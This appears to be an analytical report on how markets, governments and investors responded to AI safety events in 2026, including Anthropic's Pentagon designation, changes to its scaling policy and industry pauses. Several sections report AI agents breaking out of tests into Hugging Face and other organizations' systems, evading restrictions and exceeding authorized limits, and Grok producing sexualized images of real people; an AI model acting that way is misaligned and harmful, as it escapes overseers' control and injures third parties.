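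New app users can explain only a small part of this growth. Adding $5 billion of annual revenue through $20-a-month subscriptions would take about 21 million new subscribers, and ChatGPT took three years to gain about 50 million. Goldman attributes Anthropic's growth partly to demand for its coding models, and Anthropic had released two new models in February.

### The government as a customer

The Defense Department imposed a penalty much larger than the loss of the $200 million contract, which was worth little more than one day's revenue at Anthropic's sales rate by the third quarter. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the supply chain risk designation also lets the government prohibit its contractors and their suppliers from using Anthropic's products. A company that sells mostly to civilian customers but does some defense work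 may therefore have to remove Claude from that work.

The government designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises defense contractors to treat the restrictions as still in force.

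Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the president's side in three major cases since 2018.

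The appeals court's reasoning suggests that not all buyers will value trustworthiness. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority pointed to the restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude. The majority held that because Anthropic was able and willing to enforce its limits, the department could reasonably worry that a critical defense system might "fail to engage". A customer that wants no limits would therefore prefer a developer that announces limits and ignores them over one that enforces them.

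Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the majority's reading makes a contractor choose between accepting the department's demands and risking the designation. If she is right about the consequences, the penalty also affects developers that never had a dispute with the Pentagon, since they now know that a refusal may lead to the designation.

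The department was punishing Anthropic for the limits it set, not out of dissatisfaction with Claude's abilities. Goldman relays reporting that the military had used a system containing Claude to help choose targets in its recent operations in Iran, so the department was still benefiting from the model's capability.

Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in mid-February, two weeks before the Pentagon's designation, and the price they paid in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion. They knew about the dispute. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists it as a risk. The higher valuation does not show that investors admired the refusal, because Anthropic's revenue was growing so quickly that they could easily have decided the lost military business was too small to matter.

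### OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that its annualized revenue rose by 70% in the third quarter and that the part from businesses doubled, according to Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026). Annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, so it must have been about $29 billion at the end of June. PYMNTS reports that the number of paying ChatGPT customers also rose slightly, so consumers did not leave in large numbers.

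The growth may still have paused in the weeks after the break-in, but the August figure that newspapers published, more than $40 billion, is too unreliable to show whether it did. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, citing the Financial Times, says that this figure included partners' sales, as did the late-September figure of nearly $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed people for the late-September figure. A Reuters report carried in Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) quoted another unnamed person for the corrected September figure of nearly $50 billion.

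If partners' sales inflated August's figure by the same proportion as September's, OpenAI's own run rate in August was about $29 billion, the same as in June. Its sales would then have been flat for about six weeks after the break-in and risen sharply when it released GPT-6 in September. This would fit with customers hesitating after the break-in and coming back for a better model.

*TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI's ARR Growth* (TickerTrends, 2026) gives a very different figure for the same month. The data firm estimates that OpenAI's run rate was already $44.5 billion on 27 August, a week before GPT-6. If so, about three-quarters of the quarter's growth came before the new model, and customers did not hesitate. TickerTrends sells its estimates and does not explain in the article how it makes them. It may have tracked the inflated August figure.

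Brockman's explanation fits the second account better. He credited GPT-5.6 Sol, a model good at programming, and ChatGPT Work, an agent that carries out longer office tasks. OpenAI launched both on 9 July, two days before the break-in began. It had also been cutting prices since June, according to Freedom Bunker. Even if a few customers left because of the break-in, these changes could easily have brought in more new ones.

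Investors had more information than the public, and the break-in did not stop them from considering a much higher valuation. They valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, and two months after the break-in it was seeking at least $1.4 trillion. It lowered this target only in late October, after the revenue correction. On the day of the correction, even funds that hold chip stocks fell 2% to 3%.

### Anthropic after its own disclosure

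Ten days after OpenAI identified its agents as the probable attackers, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests it had set up incorrectly. The incidents dated back to April, and Anthropic reported a fourth in September.

Anthropic's growth then slowed sharply. Business Standard reports that its run rate passed $65 billion in July. By the end of September it was about $71 billion, up 9% in two months after rising about 38% in the previous two. Revenue also grew by fewer dollars in the third quarter than in the second.

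Customers had other reasons to spend less. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* blames the slow quarter on rules for keeping customers' data, users' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. It also mentions claims that businesses use less AI in the summer. Growth picked up again in October, a month after Anthropic disclosed the fourth break-in. If the break-ins had been the main cause of the slowdown, the new disclosure should have prolonged it.

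This event also combines a failure with good conduct. Customers may have disliked the break-ins but respected Anthropic for reporting them, and these reactions would partly cancel out in its revenue. Other developers deciding whether to disclose their own incidents therefore can't use one revenue figure to estimate what disclosure would cost them.

Investors learned about the break-ins from the prospectus as well as the news. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the prospectus's 335 pages describe risks, including models gaining access to other organizations' systems. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) notes that the filing mentions the recent incidents. Even so, investors ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic was selling, according to The National's *Anthropic shares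 close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026), and the company priced the shares above its expected range.

The share price closed 17% above the offer price on the first day and at one point fell below it. By 3 December it was 45% above the offer price, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The break-ins had been public for months, so they cannot explain such large movements within two weeks.

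The shares also gave investors little power over safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance investors' financial interests against the public benefit, that an independent trust will generally choose most of the directors, and that the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders. Investors accepted these terms, so a legal commitment to weigh other people's interests at least did not prevent the largest stock market listing on record.

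Anthropic's prospectus did not present it as a company that would give up profit for safety. thezvi thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs to reduce it, and that Anthropic will not slow development of its most advanced models on its own. If Anthropic had expected investors to pay more for costly precautions, it would have had good reason to emphasize them. But its lawyers may have wanted to avoid promises that shareholders could later sue over, so the filing is only weak evidence of what Anthropic thinks investors want.

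### A model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. OpenAI had released GPT-6 less than four weeks earlier, and the company's sales were surging.

The surge ended almost immediately, and OpenAI's run rate did not grow in October or November. Pessimists about competition would expect this when a developer delays a release, but the people who described the slowdown to The Wall Street Journal mainly blamed GPT-6.2, a later model that OpenAI did release. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6.1 Terra in October, at half the price of two of its other models, so customers still had new products to buy.

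The size of the slowdown depends on the start date. TickerTrends estimates that the run rate rose by 13.4% in the four weeks to 24 September and by only 1.9% between 2 October and 25 November. Its summary omits the eight days in between, when its estimate jumped by about 9%, from $50.4 billion to $55.2 billion. Counting from 24 September instead raises the later growth to 11.5%. OpenAI's own figures show no such jump, so it may have come from TickerTrends' estimation method.

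According to TickerTrends, OpenAI's run rate rose by about $6 billion in the four weeks around the release of GPT-6. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have added as much, each month of delay cost OpenAI about $0.5 billion in revenue, or about an eighth of its monthly total. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the run rate was already rising before GPT-6 came out and a smaller update might have attracted fewer new customers.

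Releasing the model could also have lost OpenAI sales. An agent that takes unauthorized actions can harm the business using it as well as other people, so OpenAI may have shelved the model partly because customers would have disliked it. The case therefore doesn't show what a developer loses by delaying a model that buyers would find excellent and that endangers only other people.

OpenAI's caution may also have hurt its sales in a less visible way. In late September, it paused training of its most capable models after another incident in which an agent got around its restrictions. If the pause made GPT-6.2 weaker, safety precautions were partly responsible for the flat sales that company insiders blamed on that model. No public evidence shows whether the pause had this effect.

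### Grok's images

xAI had a D on the AI Safety Index when users of X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people in late December 2025. Grok produced sexualized images of many women and some children, which X displayed publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot in January, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation into X. xAI restricted the feature in the middle of the month.

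American consumers did not abandon Grok. The research firm Apptopia estimated that Grok's share of the US chatbot market rose from 14% in December to about 18% in January. X promotes Grok to its many users, which had helped the chatbot grow long before the scandal. Some people probably also started using Grok because of the feature that was hurting others, much as New York drivers chose garages that would pass their cars.

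xAI announced on 6 January, while the scandal was spreading, that it had raised $20 billion, more than the $15 billion it had sought. Investors had presumably agreed to most of this before they knew about the images. In February SpaceX bought xAI at a value of $250 billion, but Elon Musk controls both companies, so that price is poor evidence of what outside investors thought.

The US government was more welcoming to Grok than Indonesia or Malaysia were. On 12 January, while Grok's developer was in the middle of a scandal over harm to the public, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would use Grok on its networks. In the same speech he promised AI without ideological constraints. Less than seven weeks later he moved to exclude Anthropic, the developer with the best safety grade, by designating it a supply chain risk.

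Hindustan Times, citing the prospectus, reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX, xAI's parent company, up to $120.5 billion for computing power from SpaceX's AI business. The agreements run into 2029, and the payments come to about $3.1 billion a month once all of the computing power is available. SpaceX has the scarce chips that Anthropic needs. Customers who pay Anthropic, the best-graded developer, therefore also help finance xAI, which received a failing grade.

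### What before-and-after comparisons can show

Fast growth can hide a moderate customer reaction. Suppose a company that would have grown 14% in a month, as Anthropic did in October, loses 5% of its sales over a scandal. It still reports about 8% growth, and outsiders cannot tell the loss from an ordinary slow month.

Analysts often use a rival's growth to estimate what would have happened without the event, but the rival may gain the customers that the company loses. If two companies have 10 million customers each and 1 million move from one to the other, their growth rates differ by 20 percentage points, although the first company lost only 10% of its customers. If an incident worries buyers about the whole industry, as the toy recalls did, both companies lose sales and the comparison shows no effect. OpenAI and Anthropic are especially poor comparisons for each other in the summer of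 2026, because both had break-ins to explain.

Developers also choose when some of these events happen. OpenAI decided to shelve a model while GPT-6 was selling well, and it might have been less willing to do so in a bad quarter. Precautions that work may leave no event to study. If a developer fixes a flaw before anyone notices, there is no date from which to measure whether customers rewarded it.

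The comparisons are better at ruling out very large effects. If the Hugging Face break-in cost OpenAI a quarter of its sales, its run rate would otherwise have reached about $67 billion in September, which would have meant growth of nearly 130% in a quarter when Anthropic grew by 47%. If the break-in cost 5% of sales, growth would otherwise have been about 80% instead of the actual 70%, which is quite possible. A loss that small would not show up in any of the public figures, but a developer that lost 5% of its sales every year would after ten years have sales about 40% below those of an otherwise identical rival.

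## How competition changes the developers that survive

The comparisons so far treat each developer's safety as fixed while its sales change. But a developer's safety changes too, partly because of competition, and this can cancel any safety gained when customers move to a safer developer.

In the first version of the three-developer example, B was both the most capable and the safest, and its growth raised average safety from 4.8 to 5.0. Suppose every developer also lowers its safety by 0.5 over the same period.

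| Developer | Share at start | Share at end | Safety at start | Safety at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 4 | 3.5 |
| B | 30% | 33.3% | 8 | 7.5 |
| C | 20% | 16.7% | 2 | 1.5 |
| Weighted average | | | 4.8 | 4.5 |

The safest developer has gained share, yet the market is less safe than it was. If s and z are a developer's share and safety at the start, and s′ and z′ are the same things at the end, the change in the average splits into two sums:

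z̄′ − z̄ = Σ (s′ − s) z + Σ s′ (z′ − z)

The first sum is selection, which contributes +0.2. The second is adaptation, which contributes −0.5.

The second sum weights each developer's change in safety by its final share, so changes by developers with larger final shares affect the average more. If only B cut its safety by 1.5 points, the average would also end at 4.5. If only C made the same cut, the average would end at 4.75.

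The shift of revenue between OpenAI and Anthropic during 2026 raised their revenue-weighted average Index score by 0.07. That gain would have vanished if each company's own score had fallen by 0.07, which is less than a quarter of the step from a C to a C+. The letter grades are too coarse to show whether this happened. Anthropic received a C+ in both December 2025 and July 2026, although it rewrote its central safety promise in between.

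### Anthropic's new condition for delay

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The May 2025 version (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025) still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic had promised to pause if its models were about to reach the next capability level before the matching safeguards were ready. As they describe it, the promise did not depend on what other developers did.

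Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and made the promise depend on competitors. The first three rows of the table paraphrase its appendix, and the last row covers the situation they leave out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
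| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
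| A competitor is close behind or ahead, and at least one cannot show that its risks are contained | No promise to delay |

Anthropic uses "highly capable" here for models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

The last row describes the race that pessimists about competition fear. A developer running level with a careless rival is under the most pressure to hurry, and Anthropic no longer binds itself in that situation. The commitment in the second row resembles the strategy of the conditional developer in the race model, who stays careful as long as its rival does. But it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from the obligation. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and it also decides for itself whether it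 has a lead.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026, has the same three situations and adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Anthropic (2026) had already explained in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Any company is free to do that, and this freedom does not commit Anthropic to anything outsiders could hold it to.

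Other parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic now promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to seek public comments from outside reviewers. In April, the trust that oversees the company gained the power to approve those reviewers. Anthropic also set public goals that it calls ambitious but not binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met one of them on 6 October, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic judged this itself by comparing the system with the outside hackers it pays to look for such weaknesses.

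Anthropic used to share the full risk reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance, but the July version promises them to at least 200 people. The company cites its growth and the sensitivity of some information. These reasons are plausible, but fewer insiders can now check the company's claims.

### Why four developers weakened their pledges

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own near a danger threshold, and that some cited competitors. The reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell wrote that companies now plan to release systems even when this is demonstrably unsafe, which overstates Anthropic's position because the company promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its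 rivals do.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members share the Institute's concerns about catastrophic risk. This may have influenced the reviewers' wording, but Anthropic's own text confirms the change at that company.

Anthropic says it loosened its promise because of competition. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this had not yet happened. Anthropic was also growing very fast when it made the change in February 2026, so it acted in anticipation of pressure and not as a last resort.

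The timing also suggests that keeping the old promise was about to require a sacrifice. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it could still rule out having reached its threshold for models that accelerate AI research, but that doing so was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like. A promise to pause requires no sacrifice while the threshold is far away. Winter's distinction between a rule and an action applies here, since for two years outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic would keep its rule under the conditions it was written for.

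New laws might also explain weaker promises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which gives their lawyers a reason to weaken what they promise. This explanation fits Anthropic poorly because, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the company wrote a separate compliance framework for that law, so the law did not force it to change its main policy.

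Imitation is harder to rule out. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic added its own conditions ten months later, and may have copied the idea or reached it independently. Either way, a developer that makes its promises conditional gives its rivals a reason to do the same, because each can then cite the others to justify its own conditions.

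### What the defenders reply

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) takes significant responsibility for the change to Anthropic's policy. He writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions explicitly allowed it to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic was committing to pause even if other developers did not, and that the company is responsible for that impression.

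Readers disputed this history in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One quoted an early description of such commitments as promises to delay if needed, and found it odd to read into it an unstated exception for when rivals did not delay. Another passage of the same description did discuss escape clauses. Both readings have some support in the text, but customers, employees and reviewers who trusted the one without an exception were relying on a guarantee Anthropic did not mean to give.

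The more important reply is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Suppose a careful developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster and a careless rival has a 10% chance. If both continue, the chance that neither causes one in a given year is 0.98 × 0.90, or 88.2%. If the careful one stops and the rival carries on as before, the chance is 90%. Continuing is therefore safer only if the careful developer's presence lowers its rival's risk from 10% to below about 8.2%.

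Anthropic's defenders believe that its research, example and influence on policy do at least this much. That is possible, but nobody has measured it. Any developer that considers itself more careful than the rest can also make this argument, and if several accept it, none of them pauses.

Axios quotes a different criticism from Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute. He blames the companies for the race itself, saying they spent years stalling regulation that could have turned their voluntary promises into law. If he is right, Anthropic's argument accurately describes a trap that the industry helped create.

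### The spread of safety frameworks

Published safety frameworks are the best evidence of change in the other direction. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had none in 2022, and all five have since published one. The Institute reports that these frameworks became fuller as American and European deadlines approached.

Dario Amodei's theory of a race to the top predicts that AI developers will copy each other's responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way this could happen through hiring. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He names neither the companies nor the practices, so outsiders cannot check the claim. thezvi suspects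 that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what researchers value.

In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach (2026) points out that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks share features with Anthropic's, but that similar regulatory pressure could have produced the resemblance. OpenAI published its first framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, more than a year before California passed SB 53. That law therefore cannot explain the early resemblance, though it may explain why later versions grew.

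But governments asked for safety frameworks before any law required them. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, both signed, but neither had published one two years later. Mistral is based in the European Union, so a public promise and approaching European rules were not enough to make it publish one.

The reviewers found that the copied frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. xAI's framework has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release. Such a document takes little effort to write. As frameworks spread, imitation or regulation seems to have raised standards on paper, but the promise to stop, their most burdensome element, became weaker at the four companies best known for making it.

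### The pauses of 2026

Several developers stopped or slowed down in 2026, even though their promises had weakened. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI paused again in late September after an agent got around its restrictions.

New evidence of risk is the obvious explanation for both pauses, because each followed an incident within weeks. Competition alone would have discouraged them. OpenAI says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), though no outsider has measured it. A shortage of computing power may have made slowing down easier, because a company short of chips for paying customers gives up less by training fewer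 models. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that, in the same September week that OpenAI was considering a slower pace, heavy use of its Astra model had forced it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin training its next model in January instead of November, and would meanwhile move technical staff to safety and security. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, he said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company paused general releases of new advanced models. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it in research on its successors.

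The delay appears to go beyond what the weakened policy requires, since Amodei presents these steps as voluntary. This somewhat supports the defenders, who said Anthropic would still pause when it saw good reason. But it does not show what Anthropic would do if a careless rival were about to overtake it, because OpenAI had already paused in September and Anthropic can recover from a six-week delay.

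Reputation may also have played a part. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic announced the pause amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies, and that its shares rose on the news. If those advocates influence where researchers choose to work, regaining their trust also has commercial value.

### Asking for joint restraint

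Calls for an industry-wide slowdown became common in the autumn of 2026. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause alongside rival laboratories at a staff meeting in September, after public warnings and resignations by researchers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called that month for voluntary slowdowns until laboratories had common standards. In November he proposed that they agree on a capability ceiling until they can monitor their models better, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

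Amodei wants legislation and proposes mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on both the speed of AI-driven research and the overall pace of development. He rejects a complete pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but thezvi objects that he does not explain how the company would find out.

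The race argument predicts such requests. In the earlier example with a 60% chance of disaster, a careless developer with a careless rival would gain 20 per round from an agreement that bound both, and lose 29 by becoming careful alone. Such a developer should publicly press for common rules but take only small steps by itself. A six-week delay announced together with a proposal for a law fits that description. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI gives nearly the same reason, arguing that cautious companies would be at a competitive disadvantage without shared standards.

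But developers were racing long before 2026, so competition alone does not explain why they began asking for limits when they did. In the model, developers gain from a common rule only when disaster is likely enough. Developers who came to think disaster more likely after agents broke out of their tests would therefore switch from resisting common rules to requesting them. Competition and new evidence of risk together explain the change better than either does alone.

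When Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Some details count against this. Anthropic's policy asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and opposes protecting companies from lawsuits merely because they comply with regulation. A company trying to protect itself from competition and liability would ask for the reverse. A shared ceiling on capability would also let slower rivals catch up with the leaders.

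An agreement would still be hard to reach. Pachocki suggests measuring progress partly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. On a logarithmic version of the measure, where lower is better, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. But every laboratory uses different data, and later stages of training can make a model more capable without changing its score, so he wants to combine several measures. OpenAI has said it will publish its perplexity figures despite their commercial sensitivity.

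Each company would also need to know that the others were keeping to the agreement. OpenAI says it now makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, who could provide some of this information. This is the clearest recent case of one developer matching another's commitment. However, thezvi reports that the companies have not given the evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).
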